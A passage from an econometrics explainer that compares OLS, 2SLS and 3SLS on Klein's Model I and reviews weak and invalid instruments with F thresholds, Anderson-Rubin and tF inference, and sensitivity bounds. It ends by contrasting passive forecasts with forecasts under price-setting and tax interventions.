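| **Consumption** | | | |
| Constant | 16.24 (1.30) | 16.55 (1.32) | 16.44 (1.30) |
| Profits | 0.193 (0.091) | 0.017 (0.118) | 0.125 (0.108) |
| Profits, last year | 0.090 (0.091) | 0.216 (0.107) | 0.163 (0.100) |
| Total wages | 0.796 (0.040) | 0.810 (0.040) | 0.790 (0.038) |
| **Investment** | | | |
| Constant | 10.13 (5.47) | 20.28 (7.54) | 28.18 (6.79) |
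| Profits | 0.480 (0.097) | 0.150 (0.173) | -0.013 (0.162) |
| Profits, last year | 0.333 (0.101) | 0.616 (0.163) | 0.756 (0.153) |
| Capital, start of year | -0.112 (0.027) | -0.158 (0.036) | -0.195 (0.033) |
| **Private wages** | | | |
| Constant | 1.50 (1.27) | 1.50 (1.15) | 1.80 (1.12) |
| Private output | 0.439 (0.032) | 0.439 (0.036) | 0.400 (0.032) |
| Private output, last year | 0.146 (0.037) | 0.147 (0.039) | 0.181 (0.034) |
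| Time trend | 0.130 (0.032) | 0.130 (0.029) | 0.150 (0.028) |

The largest change is in the effect of current profits on investment. With OLS, firms appear to invest an extra 48 cents for each extra dollar of profit. But in the solved model in SAS's *Klein's Model I Estimated with LIML and 3SLS*, an unexplained extra dollar of investment also raises profits by 97 cents in the same year. The estimated effect of current profits falls to 15 cents with 2SLS and to about zero with 3SLS, while the estimated effect of the previous year's profits is larger with both methods than with OLS. In the wage equation, the OLS and 2SLS estimates hardly differ.

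The third stage improves precision only modestly, reducing the standard errors of the slopes by 4% to 12% compared with 2SLS. Brundy and Jorgenson measured the gain by adding up the variances of all the coefficients in an equation. On that measure, 2SLS has 2.7% more variance than 3SLS for consumption, 5.9% more for wages and 22.1% more for the whole model. They print 29.8% for investment, but the variances in their table imply 23%. Nearly all of the model's total variance comes from the constant in the investment equation, so the 22.1% is a poor measure of the precision gained for the slopes.

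SAS reports the same 3SLS coefficients but standard errors about 11% larger, because it divides the squared residuals by 17, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The 2SLS and 3SLS columns in the table use a divisor of 21. With so few years of data, the choice of divisor matters as much as the third stage.

Some of the changes between 2SLS and 3SLS are also uncomfortably large. For a single coefficient, the Hausman test divides the change by the square root of the difference between the two squared standard errors. The result is 2.6 for profits in the investment equation and 2.3 for profits in the consumption equation. Values above 2 usually count as evidence against 3SLS, but that threshold comes from large-sample theory and is only a rough guide here. Still, the model could easily be misspecified. Renfro points out that it covers the Depression but has no interest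 rates, money supply or financial markets. If any of these belongs in the investment equation and is correlated with the instruments, 3SLS would carry the error into the consumption and wage equations.

An analyst can also recalculate Σ̂ from the 3SLS residuals and repeat the third stage until the estimates stop changing. In large samples, this does not change their precision. For Klein's model, the iteration took 22 rounds and moved the estimated effect of profits on investment to -0.36, with a standard error of 0.26.

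### A different procedure with the same name

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) uses the name 3SLS for something else. The paper is about data augmentation, the machine-learning practice of training a model on altered copies of its examples, such as rotated photographs. An appendix illustrates simultaneity with a market of the same form as the running example. The observed taste shifter Z appears in the demand equation, but the sellers' equation contains no observed outside variable.

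Akbar and colleagues want to predict how much people would buy if a producer set the price. They first estimate the sellers' equation in two stages, using Z as an instrument. In a third stage, they regress quantity on the residual of that equation. They cite Zellner and Theil, but their procedure doesn't use a covariance matrix or estimate the equations jointly. Zellner and Theil's method could not estimate demand in this market, because the demand equation includes every recorded variable and so is not identified.

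Nor does the regression give the slope they are after. In the original running market, without the rumours, the first two stages correctly estimate the sellers' slope as 0.5. The residual is P - 0.5Q = V, and the reduced form is Q = (U - V)/1.5. Regressing quantity on the residual therefore gives

Cov(V,Q) / Var(V) = -1/1.5 = -0.67.

If a producer raises the price by one unit and holds it there, quantity falls by one unit, so the right answer is -1. The figure of -0.67 is the change in quantity when sellers ask one unit more for any given quantity but keep responding to sales. As quantity falls, they lower the price part of the way back, and it ends up only 0.67 higher. The regression estimates b/(1 - bc), where b is the demand slope and c is the sellers' slope. This equals b only if one of the slopes is zero, in which case there is no feedback.

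The residual can still give the right answer if the analyst uses it as an instrument for the price:

Cov(V,Q) / Cov(V,P) = (-2/3) / (2/3) = -1.

This reverses Arellano's suggestion, described earlier, of using the demand residual to identify supply. It doesn't require records of W, and it can be more precise than using W because it uses all cost shifts, not just those due to the raw material. After 200 days the standard error is about 0.15, including the uncertainty from estimating the sellers' slope, compared with 0.21 when W is the instrument.

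The assumption that U and V are uncorrelated replaces the missing instrument. Econometricians call this a covariance restriction, and Jerry Hausman and William Taylor showed in 1983 how such restrictions turn the residuals of one equation into instruments for another. Ordinary 3SLS estimates the covariance between the disturbances and uses the estimate for weighting, but it cannot use prior knowledge that the covariance is zero.

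The appendix example of Akbar and colleagues satisfies the restriction if its two noise terms are independent, as they assume for their models in general. But their main model also allows an unobserved common cause to affect both variables, and the restriction then fails. In the market with rumours, for example, U and V have a covariance of 0.5, so Cov(V,Q) is -1/3 and Cov(V,P) is 5/6. The estimated demand slope is then -0.4 with the residual as the instrument, but still -1 with W, because the rumours are unrelated to the price of the raw material.

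## What happens when an instrument is weak or invalid?

An instrument may meet the conditions of relevance, exclusion and independence only roughly. It is weak if it moves the explanatory variable so little that chance variation in the sample is about as large as its effect. It is invalid if exclusion or independence fails. More data can fix weakness but not invalidity, and an instrument that is both weak and invalid can give worse estimates than OLS.

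### A denominator close to zero

Suppose the variance of the raw-material price W in the running example is 0.02 instead of 0.5, and the variance of other costs rises to make up the difference, so that the OLS slope is still 0. The denominator of the instrumental-variable ratio, Cov(W,P), falls from 1/3 to 0.013. In samples of 200 days, the sample covariance typically differs from this value by about 0.008, and it has the wrong sign in about one sample in twenty. The standard error of the demand slope rises from 0.21 to 1.06.

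The errors also become much more lopsided than with the original W. In a typical sample of this size, W and U have a chance covariance of about 0.014, positive or negative. With everything else at its population value, a positive covariance gives an estimated slope of -0.2 with a reported standard error of 0.65, and a negative one gives -2.6 with a standard error of 2.8. The two samples are equally likely, but the one whose estimate has moved towards OLS looks four times as precise. In that sample, the chance covariance also makes W seem to move the price more than it does.

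With a chance covariance twice as large, the estimate is +0.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and the usual 95% interval excludes the true slope of -1. An equally large negative covariance gives an estimate of -8, but the standard error is 17, so the interval still includes the true slope. The usual intervals are therefore too narrow mainly when the estimate is near the OLS slope or beyond it. If W did not affect the price, the estimates would scatter around the OLS slope, half above 0 and half below.

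Many weak instruments are more dangerous than one, because the estimate moves towards OLS without a large standard error to indicate the problem. The best-known case is a 1991 study of schooling and earnings by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, which used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. Children born late in the year start school younger, so attendance laws keep them there longer. Some versions of the analysis combined quarter of birth with other variables to make 180 instruments. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) recounts that John Bound and two co-authors later replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones and got much the same estimates and standard errors.

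### The first-stage F statistic

Researchers usually measure an instrument's strength by the F statistic of the first-stage regression. With one instrument, F is the square of the ratio of its first-stage coefficient to its standard error. With several, F is used to test whether all their coefficients are zero, and it averages about 1 if they are. With 200 days of data, F is about 100 in the original market and about 4 when the raw-material price hardly varies.

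Douglas Staiger and James Stock made 10 the customary threshold for F in 1997. The reasoning is clearest with many instruments. F compares the price variation that the instruments explain with what the same number of irrelevant variables would explain by chance. When F is 10, about a tenth of the variation in the fitted price is chance, and that tenth is as contaminated by buyers' keenness as the price itself. 2SLS then has roughly a tenth of the bias of OLS. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one of two criteria behind the rule. The other is that a nominal 5% test should reject a true hypothesis at most 15% of the time.

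Stock and Motohiro Yogo published more exact thresholds in 2005, but most researchers kept using an F threshold of 10 and intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022), in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, calculated how unreliable these intervals can be with a single instrument. In the worst case, where the disturbances of the outcome equation and the first stage are perfectly correlated, the usual 95% interval guarantees only 85% confidence, even if a researcher requires an F above 16.38, a value from the Stock–Yogo tables. A true 5% test requires either raising the F threshold to 104.7 or keeping it at 10 and replacing 1.96 with 3.43.

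The tF procedure, the correction Lee and colleagues prefer, multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on F instead of applying a threshold. The factor is 1.75 at F = 10, 1.26 at about 25, 1.10 at about 50, and 1 from 104.7 upwards. The confidence interval is the whole number line when F is below 3.84. Lee and colleagues applied the procedure to single-instrument regressions from 61 papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2013 and 2019. About a quarter of the results that had an F above 10 and were significant under the usual test lost their significance. In a 2020 draft, at least half had lost it under the two fixed rules.

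At the Fulton fish market, storms raised the log price by 0.34 with a standard error of 0.07, so F is about 24 and the correction factor is about 1.27. The correction widens the interval for the demand elasticity from [-2.0, -0.2] to [-2.2, 0.1], which includes zero.

A study can have a large F and still be unlikely to detect the effect it is looking for. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated 2SLS with a small true effect of 0.1 and reports that a study with F = 10 would detect the effect only 8–10% of the time, whatever the sample size. At F = 100, the chance was still below 20%. Even so, *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) describes an F above 10 as a widely used rule of thumb for a strong instrument.

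### The Anderson-Rubin test

A test that T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949 avoids the division altogether. To test whether the demand slope is some value b₀, the analyst

1. calculates Q - b₀P for every day;
2. regresses it on W;
3. rejects b₀ if the coefficient on W differs significantly from zero.

If b₀ is the true slope, Q - b₀P is the disturbance U, which is unrelated to any valid instrument, even a weak one. The 95% confidence set contains every b₀ that the test does not reject at the 5% level. In the running market example, Q - b₀P has zero covariance with W when b₀ = -1. When b₀ = 0, it is just Q, whose covariance with W is -1/3. With one instrument, testing for a zero slope therefore means testing whether W affects the quantity.

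If F is below 3.84, the 95% set has infinite length. With the nearly constant raw-material price, that would happen in about six samples out of ten. An infinite set is appropriate when the data cannot determine the slope. *Consistency without Inference* (Young, 2022) cites Jean-Marie Dufour's proof that a method which almost always gives finite intervals cannot have correct coverage when identification may be arbitrarily poor. With several instruments, the set can also consist of separate pieces, or be empty if no slope makes the residual unrelated to all of them.

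With storms as the instrument in the Fulton data, the published figures imply an Anderson-Rubin interval of roughly -2.2 to -0.2, which excludes zero. The tF interval includes zero because it allows for the worst possible correlation between the disturbances, an allowance the Anderson-Rubin interval doesn't require. Few researchers report the Anderson-Rubin test; Lee and colleagues found it for fewer than 3% of the regressions in their sample.

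### How serious is weakness with one instrument?

Angrist and Kolesár think the worry about single instruments is overdone. The distortion depends on the strength of the instrument and on the correlation between the disturbances of the outcome equation and the first stage, which they call endogeneity. If that correlation is below 0.565 in absolute value, the usual 5% test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even with a useless instrument. If it is below 0.76, the error rate stays under 10%. As the instrument weakens, the estimate gets worse, but its standard error also grows.

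They calculated the correlation for three well-known studies, on schooling and earnings, family size and mothers' employment, and class size and test scores. It never exceeded 0.47. They also argue that it is usually limited. When the controls and the instrument explain little, it is approximately

(standard deviation of P / standard deviation of Q) × (OLS slope - true slope),

with P as the explanatory variable and Q as the outcome. In data on individuals, one cause seldom accounts for much of the variation in an outcome, so this product is small. In the schooling example, it would be about 0.41 even if the true return to a year of school were twice the OLS estimate.

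This argument is less reassuring for markets with strong feedback. In the running market the correlation is 0.71, or 0.58 with the nearly constant raw-material price, so the usual test can reject somewhat too often. At Fulton the correlation is about 0.3 if the elasticity is -1.08, but about 0.6 if the elasticity is -2, a value the data do not exclude.

Angrist and Kolesár object more strongly to discarding results because F is low. With a weak instrument, F tends to be high in samples where the instrument happens to move with the disturbance. In the market with the nearly constant W, samples with an F of exactly 10 give an average slope of about -0.5, halfway from the true slope to the OLS estimate. Checking only that the first-stage coefficient has the expected sign is better, because it roughly halves the median bias and barely changes the intervals' coverage.

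Keane and Neal (2023), in *Instrument strength in IV estimation and inference*, are more cautious because of the asymmetry described above. Standard errors are too small where the estimate is closest to OLS, so the t-test easily finds effects in the direction of the OLS bias and often misses effects in the other direction. In *Robust Inference for the Frisch Labor Supply Elasticity*, Keane and Neal (2023) estimate that the elasticity of young men's hours with respect to wages is 0.60, but the estimate is insignificant by the t-test. They attribute this to the test and recommend the Anderson-Rubin test instead. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) reports the asymmetry even when F is in the thousands, and proposes an F of at least 50 for studies of the returns to education.

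Angrist and Kolesár reply that an interval is reliable if it covers the truth in 95% of all samples, regardless of which side of the truth its misses fall on. The disagreement is more about this standard than about the calculations. The side matters to a reader who wants to know whether 2SLS has avoided the OLS bias. The Anderson-Rubin interval is also not much longer when the instrument is reasonably strong. Angrist and Kolesár put the extra length at 15–32% at F = 16 and 9–18% at F = 25.

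### How weakness magnifies a slight violation

All these corrections assume that the instrument is valid. If W is correlated with U, the term Cov(W,U) no longer drops out of the derivation of the ratio, and the estimate converges on

b + Cov(W,U) / Cov(W,P).

The second term is the bias. A weak instrument makes its denominator small, so even a slight correlation between the instrument and the disturbance can produce a large error. The table shows the estimated demand slope in a very large sample when the correlation between W and U is 0.05 or -0.05. The true slope is -1.

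| Estimator | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation -0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2SLS, variance of W = 0.5 | -0.86 | -1.16 |
| 2SLS, variance of W = 0.02 | -0.40 | -2.00 |
| OLS | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the weak instrument and a correlation of -0.05, 2SLS is as far from the truth as OLS, in the opposite direction. In general, 2SLS with one instrument has the smaller bias only if

|corr(W,U)| < |corr(P,U)| × |corr(W,P)|.

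A large F statistic does not rule out this bias, because F grows with the sample while the bias stays the same. After 20,000 days, the weak instrument with a correlation of 0.05 would have an F of about 420. The estimate would be close to -0.40 with a standard error of 0.07, so the analyst would be confident of the wrong slope. *Testing Whether Flexible Controls Change the IV Estimate* (2026) cites Stevenson's argument that bias can be substantial even with an F above 200 once researchers have discretion over their analysis.

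### What overidentification tests can detect

When an equation is over-identified, an analyst can test whether its instruments imply the same coefficients. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) describes the standard test, which Denis Sargan proposed in 1958 and Lars Hansen extended in 1982. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates the equation by 2SLS, regresses the residuals on all the instruments, and multiplies this regression's R² by the number of observations. If the instruments are valid and strong, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus instruments. A large value suggests that at least one instrument is invalid.

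Suppose sellers' wages are a second cost shifter and a valid instrument, while a higher raw-material price makes buyers fear a shortage, as in the earlier example. Wages then give a demand slope of -1, and the raw-material price gives -0.4. With enough data the test rejects, but it does not show which instrument is invalid. If higher wages caused the same fear, both instruments would give -0.4 and would pass the test, because it detects only disagreement between instruments. The weather indicators at Fulton could share an error in this way, since any storm that makes other fish scarce would affect them all.

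With a single instrument, there are no estimates from other instruments to compare. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a set of guidelines for agricultural and applied economists, adds that if the explanatory variable is continuous, testing an instrument's validity requires further assumptions, whatever the data.

A rejection does not prove that an instrument is invalid either. Valid instruments can give different estimates if they change the treatment of people who respond to it differently, which a later section discusses. In many of the simulations in *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025), the test also rejected valid instruments far too often when they were weak and the variance of the disturbance changed between observations. An alternative, the KP test, did not. These results cast doubt on some published rejections.

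Sometimes a placebo test is more informative. Lal and colleagues recommend looking for a group in which the instrument cannot affect the explanatory variable. If the instrument still predicts the outcome in that group, it must work through some other channel.

### Bounding the damage

Instead of assuming that the direct effect of an instrument is exactly zero, an analyst can ask how the answer changes as that effect grows. If W shifts demand by d units for each unit, and its first-stage coefficient is π, the true slope is

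b = (instrumental-variable ratio) - d/π.

Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi developed this idea in 2012. The analyst chooses a plausible range for d, calculates an interval for each value in it, and reports an interval that covers them all. A placebo test can supply a value for d.

At Fulton, π is 0.34. Suppose storms directly raise demand for whiting by up to 10% because other fish are scarce, or lower it by up to 10% because customers stay at home. The estimated elasticity then lies between about -1.4 and -0.8. Allowing for sampling error as well widens this range to about -2.3 to 0.1. The estimate would be zero only if storms directly cut demand by about 30%. An effect that large is hard to believe, so sampling error is the more pressing problem in this study.

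Similar methods exist for other settings. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) reanalyses an experimental study of whether voting is a habit. Some Americans received a message that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted, and this message served as an instrument for voting in that election. Under the original assumptions, voting once raises the chance of voting next time by 12.8 percentage points. But people may remember the message, in which case it could affect their next vote directly. The paper therefore replaces the single figure with bounds.

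*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) shows that a partly valid instrument gives bounds between those for a perfect instrument and those for no assumptions, and that these bounds can be much narrower than the no-assumption bounds. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) adapts the Anderson-Rubin test to instruments with direct effects.

The range for d is hard to choose because the data do not supply it, and thinking of the other channels requires knowledge of the case. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) discusses a study of communist Poland that used the number of local priests who secretly worked for the security service as an instrument for surveillance. These priests may also have indoctrinated their parishioners, in which case they influenced parishioners directly and not only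 through surveillance.

### Rain as an instrument for everything

Rain can be an invalid instrument even though people do not control it. Researchers have used it to study the effect of income on civil war, reasoning that poor rains ruin harvests and make people poorer. But rain also affects fighting in ways other than through income. According to a post on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, a heavy rainy season in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months, and bad weather makes it difficult to assemble large groups.

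In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon treats the many studies that use weather as an instrument as evidence against the instrument's validity. Each study must argue that weather affects the variable it is an instrument for. That variable is then a possible second route from weather to the outcome in any study that uses weather as an instrument for a different variable. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 such potential violations. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses an earlier version of the paper, which counted 137.

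A potential violation biases an estimate only if the variable involved affects that study's outcome, and the effect may be too small to matter. Mellon therefore also ran a sensitivity analysis. According to a summary by PoliSciData, plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results. The Fulton study is less vulnerable than most, because storms at sea can affect a restaurant owner's order for whiting in fewer ways than rain can affect a civil war.

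Rainfall can also be correlated with social outcomes by accident, because nearby places have similar rainfall and many social outcomes follow regional trends. In the simulations of *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), standard tests rejected true null hypotheses in up to 99% of cases. The paper found the same problem in a study of rain and election turnout in Norway by using rainfall on days without an election.

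### What surveys of published work have found

Young re-examined 1,309 2SLS regressions from 30 papers in American Economic Association journals. He kept each paper's specification and assumed its instruments were valid, so he was testing only the statistical inference. He then removed observations, simulated data resembling the originals, and recalculated significance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data.

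Many results depended on very few observations. In the average paper, 39% of the results that were significant at the 5% level lost significance when Young deleted a single observation, or a single cluster of related observations. With two deleted, 58% did. F statistics were also unreliable. In simulations of the papers with the most influential observations, irrelevant instruments produced an F above 10 in up to 60% of cases with the standard formula and up to 12% with the robust one.

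The 2SLS estimates were often far from the OLS estimates but too imprecise to show that OLS was wrong. Among the papers' main results, the two estimates differed by more than half the OLS value in 73% of cases, but the usual 95% confidence interval for 2SLS included the OLS estimate in 67%. Across all regressions, one version of the bootstrap lowered the share of significant results from 53% to 34%, and another left it unchanged. Young stresses that these findings do not make OLS trustworthy.

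Lal and colleagues found 114 articles in three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2022 that relied on a linear instrumental-variable design with one endogenous variable. They replicated 67 of these articles, which contained 70 designs. The typical 2SLS standard error was 3.8 times the OLS one. Eight designs had an F below 10 after a correction for unequal variances and clustering. The original articles reported no significant effect in 10% of the designs, while the Anderson-Rubin test gave no significant effect in 17%. Among the 54 designs with a single instrument, the tF procedure gave no significant effect in 35%.

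The 2SLS estimate was larger in magnitude than the OLS estimate in 68 of the 70 designs. The median ratio of the 2SLS magnitude to the OLS magnitude was 3.4, and the ratio was at least 5 in a third of the designs. Researchers usually use instruments because they fear that OLS exaggerates an effect. In just 21% of these studies, the researchers said they expected OLS to understate it. The ratio was larger for weaker instruments among the 58 observational designs, but it had no clear relation to instrument strength among the 12 designs based on randomised experiments.

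Lal and colleagues think this pattern arises mainly because instruments are invalid and their weakness magnifies the resulting bias. The pattern fits the bias formula, but it would also arise if journals preferred significant results. If its standard error is 3.8 times as large, a 2SLS estimate must be 3.8 times as large as the OLS estimate to be equally significant, and weaker instruments require even larger estimates. Lal and colleagues acknowledge that such selection probably contributes, and they consider measurement error and differences in people's responses less likely explanations. The comparison with experiments is suggestive, but it includes only twelve experimental designs, and the 2SLS estimate was larger than the OLS estimate in all of them, with a median ratio of 2.2. A 2SLS estimate larger than OLS is therefore not enough to show that an instrument is invalid. A ratio above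 10 is more suspicious, because it occurred in a fifth of the observational designs and in none of the experiments.

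## How does predicting under an intervention differ from estimating an effect?

Even a strong, valid instrument gives only a slope, which people usually want for forecasting. At the end of his 1943 paper, Haavelmo asked what structural equations are for and separated two kinds of forecast. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, quotes his answer, which was to consider "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". A passive prediction forecasts one variable from another while the system keeps working as it did during data collection.

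Haavelmo's example was a small model of national income. Households spend a fixed share of any extra income, say 60 pence of each pound. Firms invest more when consumption has grown since the previous year, say 25 pence for each pound of growth. Income is the sum of consumption and investment. Suppose a forecaster who knows last year's consumption learns that this year's income is one pound higher than expected. Haavelmo's formulas, which Bjerkholt (2010) reprints in *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*, imply that the forecast of consumption should rise by between 60 and 80 pence. The figure is above 60 because an unexplained burst of household spending would itself have raised income, and it is nearer 80 the more erratic household spending is compared with investment.

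In the planning problem, the government varies its own spending to keep income at a chosen level, whatever households and firms do, so consumption no longer affects income. If the government chooses a level one pound higher, average consumption rises by 60 pence, as the structural equation implies. Haavelmo thought this natural because the government is now performing the kind of experiment the economist had in mind when writing the equation.

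Jakob Marschak, who became research director of the Cowles Commission in 1943, had drawn the same distinction in a November 1941 note asking the Rockefeller Foundation for money to employ Haavelmo. He called predicting uncontrollable events "meteorological" inference and estimating a policy's effects "engineering" inference, and warned that the two often need quite different regression coefficients. In 1950 he added that economists have the aims of engineers but the data of meteorologists.

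OLS can still be useful for prediction when nobody intervenes. When Marschak asked in 1943 whether OLS was good enough for forecasting, Haavelmo agreed that it was consistent for such passive predictions. But he thought estimating the structure might have one advantage even for these. His formulas for forecasting consumption and investment from last year's consumption contain four coefficients that depend on only three unknown parameters, and two separate regressions would ignore this connection. He was not sure which method would give better estimates.

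### What a forecast needs besides a slope

An effect is a difference, so the demand slope of -1 in the running market example is not enough to work out how many units a shopkeeper should stock. The analyst also needs a starting quantity to add the change to, and an assumption about what the disturbance will be after the intervention.

The forecast also depends on the kind of intervention. A setting intervention, which Pearl writes as do(P = p), fixes a variable from outside, which cuts the feedback to it. To work out its consequences, the analyst replaces the equation that determined the price with P = p and leaves the demand equation unchanged. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed deleting the equation in 1960; Haavelmo had instead kept it and added an adjustable term. A shift intervention, such as a tax, adds a term to an equation and leaves the feedback in place.

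In this notation, the structural coefficient is the change in the average of Q when someone raises p by one unit in do(P = p). With several explanatory variables, each coefficient is the effect of setting that variable one unit higher while holding the others fixed, according to *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2000). If the price of coffee rises and nobody holds the price of tea fixed, tea sellers may raise their prices too, and coffee sales will then change by a different amount. A forecast of a coffee tax's effect usually needs to account for such changes in the price of tea.

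### Four forecasts for a price of 2

Suppose the equations of the running market, Q = -P + U and P = 0.5Q + V, describe the same good in many towns, each with its own disturbances. As before, prices and quantities are deviations from their means, the variances of U and V are 2 and 1, and the disturbances are normal and uncorrelated. In all four cases below the price is 2, so the demand equation gives

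Q = -2 + U.

The forecasts differ only because the analyst knows different things about U.

In the first case nobody intervenes, and the analyst reads that the price in some town is 2. A high price suggests keen buyers. Among towns with price p, the average of U is

E[U | P = p] = p × Cov(P,U) / Var(P) = p × (2/3) / (2/3) = p.

At a price of 2, U therefore averages 2, and the expected quantity is -2 + 2 = 0. The OLS slope of 0 gives the same forecast.

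Now suppose a regulator picks a town at random and sets the price at 2 without looking at the buyers. The price then gives no information about them, so U averages 0 and the expected quantity is -2.

If the regulator instead picks towns where the price is now 1, the old price is still informative about U, which averages 1 in those towns. If buyers remain as keen as they were, the expected quantity after the regulator sets the price at 2 is -2 + 1 = -1.

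Finally, in a particular town, the price is now 1 and the quantity is 2. The analyst can calculate the town's demand disturbance exactly, since U = Q + P = 3. If the regulator sets the price there at 2 and U does not change, the quantity will be -2 + 3 = 1.

| Case | Average of U | Expected quantity | Variance of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst observes a price of 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
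| Regulator sets 2 in a random town | 0 | -2 | 2 |
| Regulator sets 2 where the price was 1 | 1 | -1 | 1.33 |
| Regulator sets 2 where the price was 1 and the quantity 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The three forecasts with a regulator follow one formula:

expected quantity = baseline + b × (new price - old price).

For the random town, the baseline is the average quantity at the average price, which is 0. For the towns with a price of 1, it is the average quantity among those towns, which is also 0 according to the OLS line. The structural slope then gives the change of -1. Because this forecast uses both slopes, an analyst who has instruments should still keep the OLS regression. In the last case, the baseline is the town's present quantity, 2.

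The last two forecasts assume that U persists. If only a share r of the present disturbance remains on average by the time the regulator acts, the forecast for the particular town becomes -2 + 3r. With r = 0.5 it is -0.5, and with r = 0 it is -2, the same as for a random town. An analyst with a good estimate of the demand slope b can measure this persistence by calculating Q - bP for successive days and seeing how quickly it fades.

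The forecast for one town also assumes that it has the same slope as every other town. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025) calls a similar assumption about demand models strong, but necessary for forecasts about individual markets. *Abduction and the Demand Curve* proves that the average response in an experiment equals each market's own demand curve only if the price and the market's hidden state have separate, additive effects on demand, as they do in the running example.

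All these figures describe what buyers want to purchase. If a regulator sets a price so low that sellers refuse to serve everyone, the quantity sold will be smaller than the quantity buyers want.

### Setting a price before and after looking

In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, Balke and Pearl (1995) worked out forecasts of this kind for coffee. Demand for coffee falls by 1.8 units for each extra dollar on its price, and the price rises by 50 cents for each extra unit of demand. Demand for tea rises by one unit for each extra dollar on the price of coffee. On average, coffee costs $5, and households want 10 units of coffee and 8 of tea.

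They posed three queries about the expected demand for coffee. In the first, someone sets the price of coffee at $7. In the second, someone sets the price at $7 and the analyst then sees that tea demand is 4 units. In the third, the analyst first sees that tea demand is 4 units, and someone then sets the price of coffee at $7. For comparison, they also calculated the passive forecast for a price of $7.

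| What the analyst observes and what happens to the price | Expected coffee demand |
|---|---|
| Analyst observes a price of $7 | 9.66 |
| Query 1: someone sets the price at $7 | 6.40 |
| Query 2: someone sets it at $7, then tea demand is 4 | 6.40 |
| Query 3: tea demand is 4, then someone sets it at $7 | 5.13 |

The first query corresponds to the regulator who picks a random town, and its answer differs from the passive forecast for the same reason as in the running market. The third corresponds to the regulator who picks towns with a price of 1, except that the clue to the disturbance comes from tea sales instead of the old price. Weak tea sales suggest that coffee is cheap, at about $4.22, partly because its drinkers are less keen than usual. Expected coffee demand before the intervention is 10.13. Raising the price from $4.22 to $7 lowers it by 1.8 × 2.78, or 5.00, to 5.13.

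In the second query, the same tea figure doesn't help with the forecast. With the price of coffee fixed at $7, tea demand depends only on that price and on what tea drinkers want, so weak tea sales give no information about coffee drinkers. We therefore need to know whether an observation was made before or after the intervention, because a figure that would change the forecast if it came from before may not change it if it came from after.

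Strictly, the third query is a counterfactual about what demand would have been at a different price. Balke and Pearl point out that a government can use the answer to decide whether to impose price controls now, if it believes the disturbance to coffee demand changes slowly. They also explain why governments in particular go wrong when they rely on past data. Taxes respond to economic conditions, so they are endogenous in the data, but a new tax comes from outside the system once a government decides on it.

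*Ralph's structural queries* (2017), a classroom exercise, covers observing a price, setting it, and setting it after observing a different price. In its market, sellers charge slightly less when they sell more, so a high price suggests weak demand. Given the exercise's income and wage, an analyst should expect demand of 94.0 if someone sets the price at 66, and 93.6 if the analyst only observes that price. At a price of 70, the forecasts are 86.0 and 82.7. Without intervention, the analyst would expect a price of 65.5. The further the observed price is from 65.5, the larger the disturbance to demand the analyst should infer.

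### A tax leaves the feedback in place

Governments more often tax a good than fix its price. Suppose sellers must pay a tax of 1 on each unit and add it to what they ask. The price equation becomes

P = 0.5Q + V + 1,

and demand is still Q = -P + U. Solving the two equations as before gives

P = (0.5U + V + 1) / 1.5

Q = (U - V - 1) / 1.5.

The price rises by 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the quantity falls by 0.67. In the town with a price of 1 and a quantity of 2, the tax would raise the price to 1.67 and lower the quantity to 1.33, if both disturbances persisted.

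Setting the price one unit higher would have reduced the quantity by a full unit. Each unit of tax changes the quantity by b/(1 - bc), so the analyst needs both the demand slope b and the sellers' slope c to forecast the tax's effect from the structural equations.

With records of the raw-material price W, there is a shortcut. A one-unit rise in W shifts the price equation exactly as the tax does, and a regression of quantity on W has a slope of

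Cov(W,Q) / Var(W) = (-1/3) / (1/2) = -0.67.

An ordinary regression on the instrument thus forecasts the effect of the tax without estimating either structural slope. Pearl credits Marschak (1953) with the general point that many policy questions require only a combination of a model's parameters. The regression works here because the tax resembles the past variation in costs. The same regression would not forecast the effect of fixing the price.

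The gap between the two kinds of intervention is larger in Haavelmo's income model. With the illustrative numbers used above, holding income £1 higher raises consumption by £0.60. If the government instead spends £1 more and lets income respond, income rises by £4 in the same year and consumption by £2.40.

### Statistical risk and causal risk

To compare forecasting rules, an analyst needs to know how wrong they are on average, and that depends on where the prices come from. Let h(P) be any rule that turns a price into a forecast of the quantity. Its statistical risk is its average squared error while the system works as before:

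statistical risk = E[(Q - h(P))²].

Its causal risk is the average squared error when someone sets the price independently of the disturbance. Akbar and colleagues define it by drawing a new price P′ at random from the same distribution as the old prices. In the running market the quantity is then -P′ + U, so

causal risk = E[(-P′ + U - h(P′))²], with P′ independent of U.

Take a rule that forecasts sP, where s is some slope. Its two risks are

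statistical risk = 4/3 + (2/3)s²

causal risk = 2 + (2/3)(s + 1)².

The first is smallest at the OLS slope, s = 0, and the second at the structural slope, s = -1.

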